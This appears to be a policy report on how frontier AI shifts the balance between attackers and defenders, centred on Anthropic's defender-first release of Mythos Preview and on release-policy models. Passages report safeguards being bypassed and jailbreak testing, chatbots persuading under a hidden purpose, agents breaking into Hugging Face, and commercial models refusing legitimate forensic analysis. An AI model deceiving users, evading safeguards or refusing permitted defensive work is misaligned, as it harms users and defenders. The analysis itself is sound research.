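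Correcting one false belief may not help people recognize the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that debunking conversations with a chatbot built no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. Debunking may therefore have to continue for as long as new false claims appear.

Chatbots look less worrying when nobody has told them to persuade. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that British participants who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as much as those who searched the web. It concludes that the move from search engines to AI may not increase belief in political misinformation. Much of the danger in persuasion therefore comes from the instructions a developer or customer gives the model, and those can change while its abilities stay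 the same.

### False content and hidden purpose

Persuasion can do harm because the argument is false or because the persuader hides what they are doing. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone:

| | Purpose disclosed | Purpose hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fair argument | A charity's chatbot asks for a donation | An assistant quietly promotes a policy its maker favors |
| Misleading argument | A party's chatbot repeats a false claim about its opponent | An assistant presents a conspiracy theory as neutral information |

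The arguments about basic income in Velez's experiment would have been ordinary advocacy if the assistant had announced its purpose. Restricting their content would also have blocked legitimate debate about welfare. But a false claim about a vaccine can mislead people even when everybody knows who is paying for it.

Disclosure does little to weaken persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably reduce its effect, although the experiment could have missed a reduction of less than about half. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion, but the estimated effect of a label was small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products. When people saw a "Sponsored" label and knew that some products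 would be promoted, 55.5% chose a sponsored product, only slightly fewer than without the warning.

An honest persuader can therefore disclose their purpose and stay almost as persuasive. But a label also does little to protect people from a false argument. The detailed rebuttal in the paired experiments protected them far more.

Concealment can even make a chatbot less persuasive. When the researchers in the shopping experiment told the model to hide its intent, the share of people who chose a sponsored product fell to 40.7%, probably because the model had to hold back. That share was still higher than when the chatbot displayed the products without arguing for them. The basic income experiment showed a similar trade-off, since a more forceful assistant would have been easier to notice.

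The two harms also need different checks. Fact-checkers can catch false claims, though they may miss true statements that create a false impression. Hidden persuasion can consist entirely of accurate statements, so finding it requires comparing a chatbot's replies over time or with those of other chatbots. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly and look for replies that become more political. Such an audit would work best on a widely available assistant that treats all its users alike. It could easily miss an assistant that tries to persuade only selected users, or a private chatbot that a campaign uses to text voters.

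## Giving defenders a model first: Claude Mythos Preview and the value of delay

A developer can also affect which side benefits by letting some people use a model before others. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it gave the model only to selected organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as good. This defender-first window is meant to help defenders more than attackers, but it is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers get another model or tool with about the same capability.

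### Who got access, and who did not

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners: three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

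IAPS's policy brief *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the program as limited to a few major technology companies. That description fits the named partners better than the 40 other organizations, but the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare or communications. On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, partly to fill these gaps. Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The program's roughly 200 members were at most about 0.1% of that number.

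The program protects more people than its member count suggests, because one repaired operating system protects everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. But a supplier can't fix a hospital's own software or close the accounts of the hospital's former employees. Starting with large suppliers was a sensible way to protect shared software, though it did much less for weaknesses that each organization has to find itself.

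### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The public got a model of the same class 63 days after the launch, but only for some kinds of work.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations have Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | US export controls lead Anthropic to suspend both new models |
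| June 26 | The US government approves Mythos 5 for some American organizations |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they detect one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

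On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, it judged that its own safeguards were ready. In more than 1,000 hours of outside testing, nobody had found a "universal jailbreak," a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had made progress toward one in a short initial test. Anthropic said it aimed to make such techniques slow and costly to find, because it thought preventing them completely was probably impossible.

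The classifiers also block some legitimate security work, such as searching code for vulnerabilities. A small company outside Glasswing got a much better programming assistant on June 9, but Opus 4.8 still handled many of its security questions. The release therefore did not fully end the defenders' exclusive access for cybersecurity.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either new model (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese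 model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension barely reduced what attackers could do with the reported technique, since they already had substitutes. It did take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders for at least two weeks. However, Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching this conclusion, and officials could not know at first how serious the problem was. The company's fix, a new classifier, blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

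### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

A head start is worth more if the withheld model is much better than what attackers already have. In June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about exploiting flaws and finding them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

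Some observers had thought the two models were equal, which Epoch AI attributes to flaws in the comparisons. Some tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Glasswing partners received. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

The advance in finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing brought a large increase in spending as well as a new model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mosk's comparison of American firms with Chinese and Russian ones has a similar problem, because the American firms received both the model and the credits. Epoch AI also cites the startup AISLE's claim that even small open models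 could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't prove that the small models were equally useful.

Mythos Preview helped defenders most clearly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saved them time. Part of this benefit came from its skill at exploitation, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. The ability that most justified restricting the model therefore also helped defenders, as the capability claim predicts. Defenders without access could still search for flaws with older models, but they had to spend more time checking the results.

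### How soon others had substitutes

By mid-May, outside tests suggested that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, matched Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Epoch AI's warnings about early versions and easy benchmarks may apply to that comparison too. An unnamed source in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that older models could do similar work with more detailed instructions. If so, skilled attackers already had a partial substitute, and the restriction mainly held back people who could not write such instructions.

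Open-weight models are especially important substitutes because no developer can withdraw them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

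Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far in the simulation. These estimates use advertised prices and leave out the attacker's other costs.

A stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3, followed in July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave it two tests:

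| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code the attacker chose | Not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had already done so. The simulated company had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected networks. But an attacker who only wants to break into poorly protected companies may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview.

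The estimates from Epoch AI and AISI suggest a very rough date for an open-weight equivalent. If ordinary progress reached Mythos Preview's level seven months after April and open-weight models followed four to seven months later, they would match it between March and June 2027. Epoch AI's full confidence interval widens the range to November 2026 through December 2027. AISI warns that its measured gap does not predict when open-weight models will reproduce the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview.

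Rival closed models probably passed Mythos Preview sooner. Mythos Preview scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which came out in November. The scores are not strictly comparable because each company's tasks are different, but the gap is large. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company offers the model to trusted defenders. Criminals can't simply buy access to it, so a rival's progress does not automatically give attackers a substitute.

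### Whom withholding delays

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who have no substitute. He divides those affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, may steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have little access until somebody releases a model publicly. Defenders often have no substitute either, because many lack the money or staff to look for one.

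Commey gives each group a rate at which it finds substitutes. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. After t years, a group with rate r has a chance of e^(−rt) of still having no substitute. Release helps the group only in that case, so the capability it adds is e^(−rt) multiplied by how useful the model is to the group. The table shows what immediate release would add after one year:

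| Case | Adversaries' rate | Defenders' rate | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commey's illustrative rates, equal usefulness | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.387 | 0.497 |
| Defenders find substitutes faster, equal usefulness | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.819 | 0.223 |
| Model five times as useful to adversaries | 2 | 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.607 |

In the first case, release adds more to defenders because more of them would otherwise still be waiting. This supports the common argument that withholding mainly hurts defenders. The second case is a counterexample because release adds almost four times as much to adversaries as to defenders. The third shows that release can favor adversaries even if they find substitutes much faster, as long as the model is useful enough to them.

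The counterexample is plausible. A bank can openly buy another company's best model, while a criminal has to avoid detection. But legitimate defenders can also have trouble using commercial models. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, commercial models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead finished the work with its own copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

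Opportunistic attackers gain the most per person from a release. If their rate is close to zero, the release gives them almost the model's full value. Whether their gain outweighs the benefit to defenders depends on how many of these attackers there are and how much damage each can do.

### Whether 63 days is long enough

Commey also calculates the chance that a defender finishes deploying protection before sophisticated adversaries have a substitute and before the public release. With defenders' deployment rate m, adversaries' substitution rate s and a window of t years, the chance is:

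m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Commey's illustrative rates are m = 2.5, an average deployment time of about five months, and s = 0.95. For the 63 days between April 7 and June 9, the calculation is:

1. t = 63/365 = 0.173 years
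2. m/(m + s) = 2.5/3.45 = 0.725
3. 1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.173) = 0.449
4. 0.725 × 0.449 = 0.33

The defender therefore has about a one in three chance of finishing in time. The adversary has a 12% chance of getting a substitute first, and there is a 55% chance that neither happens before the release. At these rates, the main problem is that the window is too short for the defender's work.

| Change to the 63-day example | Chance of protection in time |
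|---|---|
| None | 0.33 |
| Adversaries take twice as long to find a substitute | 0.34 |
| The window lasts twice as long | 0.50 |
| Defenders deploy twice as fast | 0.54 |

A longer window does not always help much. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average (m = 0.5) and adversaries take only three months (s = 4). A year's head start then gives a chance of just 0.11, and even an unlimited head start could not raise it above one in nine (about 0.111).

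Actual defenders differ widely in speed. A well-staffed company that needed a month on average (m = 12) would have a 0.83 chance of finishing within the 63 days. The open-source maintainers who got Anthropic's early reports had a repair rate of 39% after five months, which corresponds to m of about 1.1 and a chance of 0.16. That estimate is rough, but the gap between the two groups is large enough to matter. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that checking, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress more than finding them did.

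Late protection still has value because attackers do not reach every organization on the first day. The formula gives only the chance of a complete head start, so it does not measure the share of damage that the window prevents.

### Where the real release differs from the model

Commey's defender-first window ends when the developer publishes the model's weights. Anthropic never published Fable 5's weights and could still monitor its use or withdraw it, as the June suspension showed. It also continued to block the most dangerous cybersecurity requests. If those safeguards worked, the window for dangerous capabilities did not close on June 9. In the extreme case where they held indefinitely, the chance of protection in time would rise from 0.33 to 0.72, and the remaining risk would come from substitutes.

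The partners started early, so 63 days is also an underestimate. Four extra weeks before April 7 would raise the chance from 0.33 to 0.42. Organizations that joined in June had much less time before Fable 5 came out, although they kept access to a less restricted model afterward.

Other differences make the formula too optimistic. Commey leaves out cases in which a repair helps attackers, as can happen when criminals study a published patch. He also assumes that the developer can keep to its announced schedule, but the export controls interrupted Anthropic's release for almost three weeks.

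The constant rates are another simplification, because they make an adversary that has not yet found a substitute equally likely to find one in any week. In reality, a new open-weight model can give many attackers and defenders a substitute on the same day, though not everyone can use it. Kimi K3's developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialized processors, which a small hospital or a lone criminal is unlikely to have.

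Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source projects. This would directly address slow deployment, which a fixed release date alone cannot do. But if the developer waits for the slowest defenders, adversaries may find substitutes, so milestones would still need a time limit.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey compares a defender-first window with three other policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the model and decides who can use it. The other two release open weights immediately, one with default safeguards and the other with minimal restrictions. He scores each policy by adding up its benefits over time and subtracting its harms, giving less weight to later years. He also subtracts one-time losses, such as those that arise because published weights can't be recalled.

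He then tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access. The table shows how often each policy scored best, first with his main ranges for the inputs and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Score at the illustrative values | Best in main ranges | Best in wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
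| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A higher score is better, so the defender-first window is narrowly the best option at the illustrative values. Its best length at those values is 1.72 years, about ten times as long as Anthropic's 63 days. Commey cautions against treating that length as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

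The percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right, because Commey spread the combinations evenly across ranges he chose, without estimating how likely each combination is in the real world. Similarly, a bridge that can withstand 80% of the wind speeds between 0 and 100 miles an hour doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of surviving the next storm, because some wind speeds are much more common than others.

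The results also depend on the ranges chosen. Controlled access wins in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, compared with 32.3% with wider ones. Within the main ranges, it wins in 2.5% of the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. Many of the defender-first window's wins are also very close, with 118 of the 642 decided by less than 0.01.

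Assumptions about benefits matter at least as much as the speed of substitution. At the illustrative values, open weights with safeguards bring more than four times as much ongoing benefit as controlled access (0.34 against 0.08). Commey varies the size of this advantage but never reverses it. The share of combinations in which controlled access does best falls from 31.5% with the smallest advantages to 6.5% with the largest. Someone who doubts that open weights bring such large benefits therefore has little reason to rely on the 43.6% share for open weights.

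Safeguards on open weights can be worthwhile even though skilled users can remove them. Under Commey's illustrative values, they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but reduce defenders' benefit by 13%. They do nothing against sophisticated adversaries, so they are most worthwhile when most of the added harm would come from casual misuse.

Anthropic's actual policy was close to controlled access for cybersecurity and a general release without open weights for most other work, so it is not one of the four. This combination could keep much of the benefit of wide access while delaying the most dangerous uses, but only if the classifiers can tell those uses from beneficial ones. Commey also warns that a developer's own preference is a poor guide to what is best for society. Controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue whether or not it gives defenders useful time. A company that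 profits from wide adoption may release weights too freely because other people bear the harm from misuse.

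## What decides which side gains

The same 63-day head start helps a company that can repair its software in a month far more than it helps a volunteer project that needs most of a year. Results in biology, fraud and persuasion also depend heavily on conditions outside the model. Comparing the cases helps show which conditions favor attackers or defenders.

### The three claims in six cases

| Case | Capability claim | Uplift claim | Outcome claim |
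|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Attacking and defending live networks | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Beginners and experts in biology | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| DNA order screening and vaccines | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Fraud | Supported | Untested | Untested |
| Persuasion | Supported | Supported for average belief, contradicted for what people would post | Untested |

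The capability claim holds in every row, but it would not hold for every technology. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give nuclear engineering as a counterexample in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Knowing how to design a uranium-enriching centrifuge does not help people build better bunkers.

The uplift claim is mostly untested because hardly anyone has given both sides the same model and compared each with people who lacked it. Such studies are hard to run even for one side. Hong and colleagues note that before their trial with 153 beginners, hands-on laboratory studies were rare, and those that existed were short, very small or both. Persuasion research comes closest to a full test, but the researchers did not compare the chatbot with the tools persuaders already had.

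However, the uplift claim can't be true of every user, though it could still be true on average. Beginners in biology gained a lot from AI on written problems but little on the central laboratory tasks. If two groups with the same aims gain different amounts from similar models, the other side's gain can match only one group's gain.

To test the outcome claim, researchers would have to separate AI's effect on total harm from the effects of everything else that changed. The number of security flaws known to have been exploited has risen, as have American fraud losses, but nobody has worked out how much of either increase AI caused. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes AI's exact effect on the frequency of cyberattacks as unknown.

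### Six features that separate the cases

AI can take over more of a defender's work when a computer can check the result, as it can for a suspected bug in Firefox but not for a firewall change on a company's network. Mozilla recalls that, until recently, anyone could get a plausible bug report from a model with little effort, while maintainers had to spend hours finding out that it was wrong. Running a test removes much of that work. But a test can prove that a bug exists without showing that it matters. In one batch of reports to the curl project, most described real problems but few described vulnerabilities.

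The consequences of a failed attempt also differ. A mistaken defensive action on a live network can shut down a business, while a bank that wrongly holds a payment may only have to call the customer, so banks can automate more of their defense. In biology, the laboratory evidence weakens the case that attackers have the advantage. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of work by a RAND team, applies to biology the common argument that attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while defenders can't fail even once. But a failed experiment can waste weeks of work, and a plot that the police discover may end in prison. Defenders also have more than one chance, since cleaner air can slow an outbreak that DNA screening failed to prevent.

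Some defenses take effect much faster than others. A bank can freeze an account within minutes, whereas the first COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year. DNA order screening is harder to classify, because fixing it required only a software update, but that update took up to two years. Even a defense that could be deployed quickly has to wait for people to develop it and agree on how to release it.

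One repair can protect many people, as a Firefox update does for everyone who installs it. After several researchers reported similar ways out of the browser's sandbox, Mozilla blocked that whole line of attack by redesigning the part those escapes relied on instead of fixing each problem separately. A rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, by contrast, helps only the people who hear it. DNA screening again falls between the two, because a shared repair helps less if attackers can easily go to a supplier that hasn't installed it.

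Private information, such as a bank's records of its customers' payments, can give defenders an advantage that a better model does not remove. In persuasion, both sides can draw on the same public facts, so neither has a similar advantage. The owner of a live network can monitor and change it, but may not do so. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that theories in which investment eventually favors defenders assume that companies will invest. In biology, defenders currently have more money, better tools and open access to science, but *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* warns that this lead could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and more widely available.

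Finally, some harm can be undone. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money before the criminal moves it, whereas a refund only moves the loss from the victim to a payment company and the criminal keeps the money. Nobody can reverse the deaths in an epidemic. In a laboratory experiment, a correction reversed the effect of a misleading chatbot, and persuasive effects often fade by themselves, but by then a person may already have voted or refused a vaccine. Equal help to both sides is therefore much more worrying when the harm is a pandemic than when it is a fraudulent payment, although reversibility does not change how often either side succeeds.

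These features are hard to combine into a score. In fraud, defenders can tolerate mistakes, act quickly and use private records, but American losses still rose by 26% in 2025. Slow deployment seems to explain the most, because it limits defenders in settings as different as volunteer software projects and vaccine development. This judgment rests on only a few cases. All six features describe the setting more than the model, so better benchmark scores are weak evidence of which side will gain.

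### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model and published it, partly to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when publishing research that could cause harm helps attackers more than defenders. Their main factors are:

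- whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession
- whether each side can understand and apply it
- how many additional people will work on a defense
- whether an effective defense exists
- how difficult and expensive it is to spread that defense

The first two factors produce what they call a "Goldilocks zone." Publication helps people most if they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not skilled enough to make it themselves. AI can widen this zone by doing some of the work of using the discovery. For example, an agent that carries out an attack helps a less skilled hacker more than a research paper would. In the largest laboratory trial, however, AI did not reliably help beginners in this way, and they still had to do the physical work themselves.

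The software cases weaken one of Shevlane and Dafoe's comparisons. They considered software relatively easy to defend because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and users may receive it automatically. This is a fair description of one flaw at a well-staffed company, but many volunteer maintainers could not keep up with the reports that AI produced. Shevlane and Dafoe give more attention to the extra people disclosure brings to a problem than to how large-scale disclosure can exhaust the people already working on it.

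Their other main argument is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than code. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop treating a familiar voice as evidence of who is speaking. The persuasion experiments fit this argument, because warnings did little to protect people. Fraud is a partial exception, because a bank can sometimes stop the payment without changing how anyone responds to a voice.

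Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detection would solve the problem, because an attacker can train a model to evade a detector. Their example is Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. When its developers filtered out the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the developers retrained the detector on many new examples. In the later phishing experiment, Claude caught every email written by an AI, but nobody had optimized those emails to evade it, so the result is weak evidence against Shevlane and Dafoe's objection.

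A deeper disagreement is over how to treat substitutes, the similar work that others will release. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing something by saying that someone else soon will. They want each researcher to consider what decision the whole field should make. An assessment of marginal risk, by contrast, takes other developers' releases as given. Suppose ten developers are about to release equally capable models. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds almost no risk, because the other nine models will be available. But if all ten held back, attackers would have none of the models. Marginal risk is a good measure of one developer's effect when its rivals' decisions are fixed, but it can leave out the risk that the developers create together.

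### Corsi, Kilian and Mallah's taxonomy

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, start from the AI system rather than from a piece of knowledge. Their taxonomy has six elements, each with two parts:

1. Raw capability: how many subjects the model covers and how skilled it is in each.
2. Access and control: who can use it, and how complex their interactions with it can be.
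3. Adaptability: how easily people can modify it or transfer its abilities to another model.
4. Release and spread: how tightly the developer controls distribution, and how easily the model fits into other products.
5. Safeguards: technical limits on the model, and monitoring of how people use it.
6. Social setting: geopolitical stability and the strength of regulation.

In persuasion, safeguards and adaptability both affect which side gains. GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories do little good if a persuader can retrain an open-weight model instead.

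In the taxonomy's worked example, on disinformation, Corsi and colleagues expect that detailed control over a model will let people write better-targeted and more convincing falsehoods. The prediction was reasonable, but targeting now looks less important than it suggests, because tailoring added very little to persuasion in the later tests with British adults.

The taxonomy is also less useful for explaining why some defenses work faster than others. Five of its six elements describe the model and how people get or use it. The sixth covers geopolitics and regulation, but does not directly address how long a defense takes to deploy, whether one repair protects everyone, or whether people can reverse the harm. An AI protein design tool could have the same rating on the first five elements whether a defender used it for DNA screening or for a vaccine, although the two defenses face very different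 delays.

Corsi and colleagues argue that attack is often easier because it takes less coordination than a full defense. Vaccines and volunteer software projects support this, but a bank can block a payment with little help from others. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the balance can differ between uses of the same system, and call for researchers to develop measurable indicators for the elements of that balance. Deployment time would be a good one to measure first.

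### Has the balance changed before?

If all these conditions matter, large changes in technology should sometimes give one side a lasting advantage. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, finds little historical evidence of this. Since the 1970s, the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of ten million, and people have adopted the internet, encryption and smartphones. Yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage.

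Tabarrok also notes that deaths in war per head of population show almost no long-term trend between 1400 and 2013, and that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude without a noticeable change in biological attacks. He suggests that the balance between attack and defense is stable because most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that favors attack or defense may therefore change the balance of power very little. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different needs strong evidence.

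Some recent evidence is consistent with this view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has so far mostly sped up or scaled up existing methods of cyberattack. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

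But AI can change which side wins even if it speeds up both sides' technical work equally. One reply to Tabarrok suggests that a fixed delay in defense may matter more as everything else gets faster. Suppose attackers need 60 days to turn a published flaw into an attack, while defenders need 10 days of technical work and 20 days for approvals. The defenders finish 30 days before the attackers. If AI makes the technical work ten times as fast on both sides but approvals still take 20 days, attackers need 6 days and defenders need 21. The defenders now finish 15 days after the attackers.

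Tabarrok's cybersecurity evidence is also imprecise, because the number of attacks could rise or fall by a large factor without attacks disappearing or taking over the world. Another reply points out that governments reveal little about their offensive operations, which makes the balance hard to judge.

#### Rare disasters

A stable average is poor evidence about rare but catastrophic events. In another reply to Tabarrok, the writer gwern gives the example of nuclear weapons far more destructive than any that countries have used in war. Such weapons appear technically possible, but a graph of past deaths can't show what they would do. Only a few countries have ever been able to consider building them, so we can't infer much from their restraint about what would happen if many more people could.

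The statistics can be misleading even if the technology doesn't change. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, there is a 36% chance of going 50 years without one (0.98^50 = 0.36). Such a gap would be unsurprising, although the chance of at least one disaster in the next 50 years would be 64%.

Tabarrok's explanation for stability is also weakest for biological attacks. Wei Dai, another respondent, points out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen isn't also trying to defend it. The historical record is therefore reasonable evidence against a collapse of cybersecurity, where attacks happen constantly, but much weaker evidence about engineered pandemics.

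#### The cost of staying safe

The balance may also look stable because defenders keep spending more to maintain it. Tabarrok reports that the US military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, a rate that would make it 4.8 times as large. He considers this roughly in line with the growth of the economy and of the internet's share of it. Even if he is right, the spending helped limit the harm.

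His follow-up, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, accepts that defenders have to adapt and argues that this is why fears of a sudden collapse are exaggerated. Long-range rifles made it easier to shoot a president, so the Secret Service bought armored cars and put presidents behind protective glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carriers it expected to lose. A new weapon therefore costs the defender at most the value of what it puts at risk.

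If the protection costs $1 billion, the number of ships destroyed would not change, but the navy would still be $1 billion worse off. The argument also holds only if effective protection exists and the defender can afford it and has time to install it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020 that airports and oil facilities had no cheap, effective defense against drones. A poorly funded hospital may be unable to afford security even when it would be worth the price.

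Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of Britain's NCSC, told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype" about ever more catastrophe in cybersecurity. But he also said that keeping the situation manageable takes many years of effort and sensible policy, and he was most worried about powerful tools reaching new groups. His view is compatible with Tabarrok's history, but it does not suggest that the balance will hold without such effort.

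#### Attacks despite a strong defense

Technology can change the balance between attack and defense without changing how much fighting there is. Ben Stewart, also replying to Tabarrok, points out that cannons made castles less useful, while machine guns and barbed wire strengthened defense in the First World War. That war was extremely deadly, so a high death rate does not prove that attackers had the advantage. A low death rate may mean that people had few reasons to fight.

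*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* makes a related argument with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states are best off when defense has a large advantage, because they can keep the peace with few weapons. As attack becomes easier, they first become worse off and then somewhat better off. In part of this range, a shift toward defense can therefore make both states worse off. The model shows that harm does not always fall as the balance shifts toward defense, though it does not apply directly to fraud, where banks don't attack scammers.

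Attackers' beliefs also matter. Another respondent cites the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who argues that states are more likely to go to war when they think attack has the advantage, whether or not it does. Such beliefs may matter less for cyberattacks, because a failed attempt harms the attacker far less than a lost war harms a state. Criminals can keep trying even when they know defenders will stop most of their attacks.

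## Matching access rules to each kind of use

One release rule can't suit both fraud and biology, because a bank can stop a fraudulent payment whichever model wrote the scam, but a vaccine may arrive months after a pandemic begins. A rule strict enough for research on pathogens would block a great deal of harmless writing, and loosening it to allow that writing could add to the risk of a pandemic that nobody can quickly contain.

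### When to restrict what a model can do

Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain of events. Somebody gets the abilities they need, misuses them and causes harm, and then the police, companies or lawmakers respond. Society can therefore restrict the model, limit the damage or punish the offender.

They generally prefer to act late in the chain, when people know more about what is happening. A developer whose model gets a question about breaking into a network often can't tell whether a criminal or a security tester is asking. But three conditions make it more worthwhile to restrict the model itself:

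- Later measures do not work well enough.
- The harm could be very large.
- The restriction stops much of the misuse and little of the good use.

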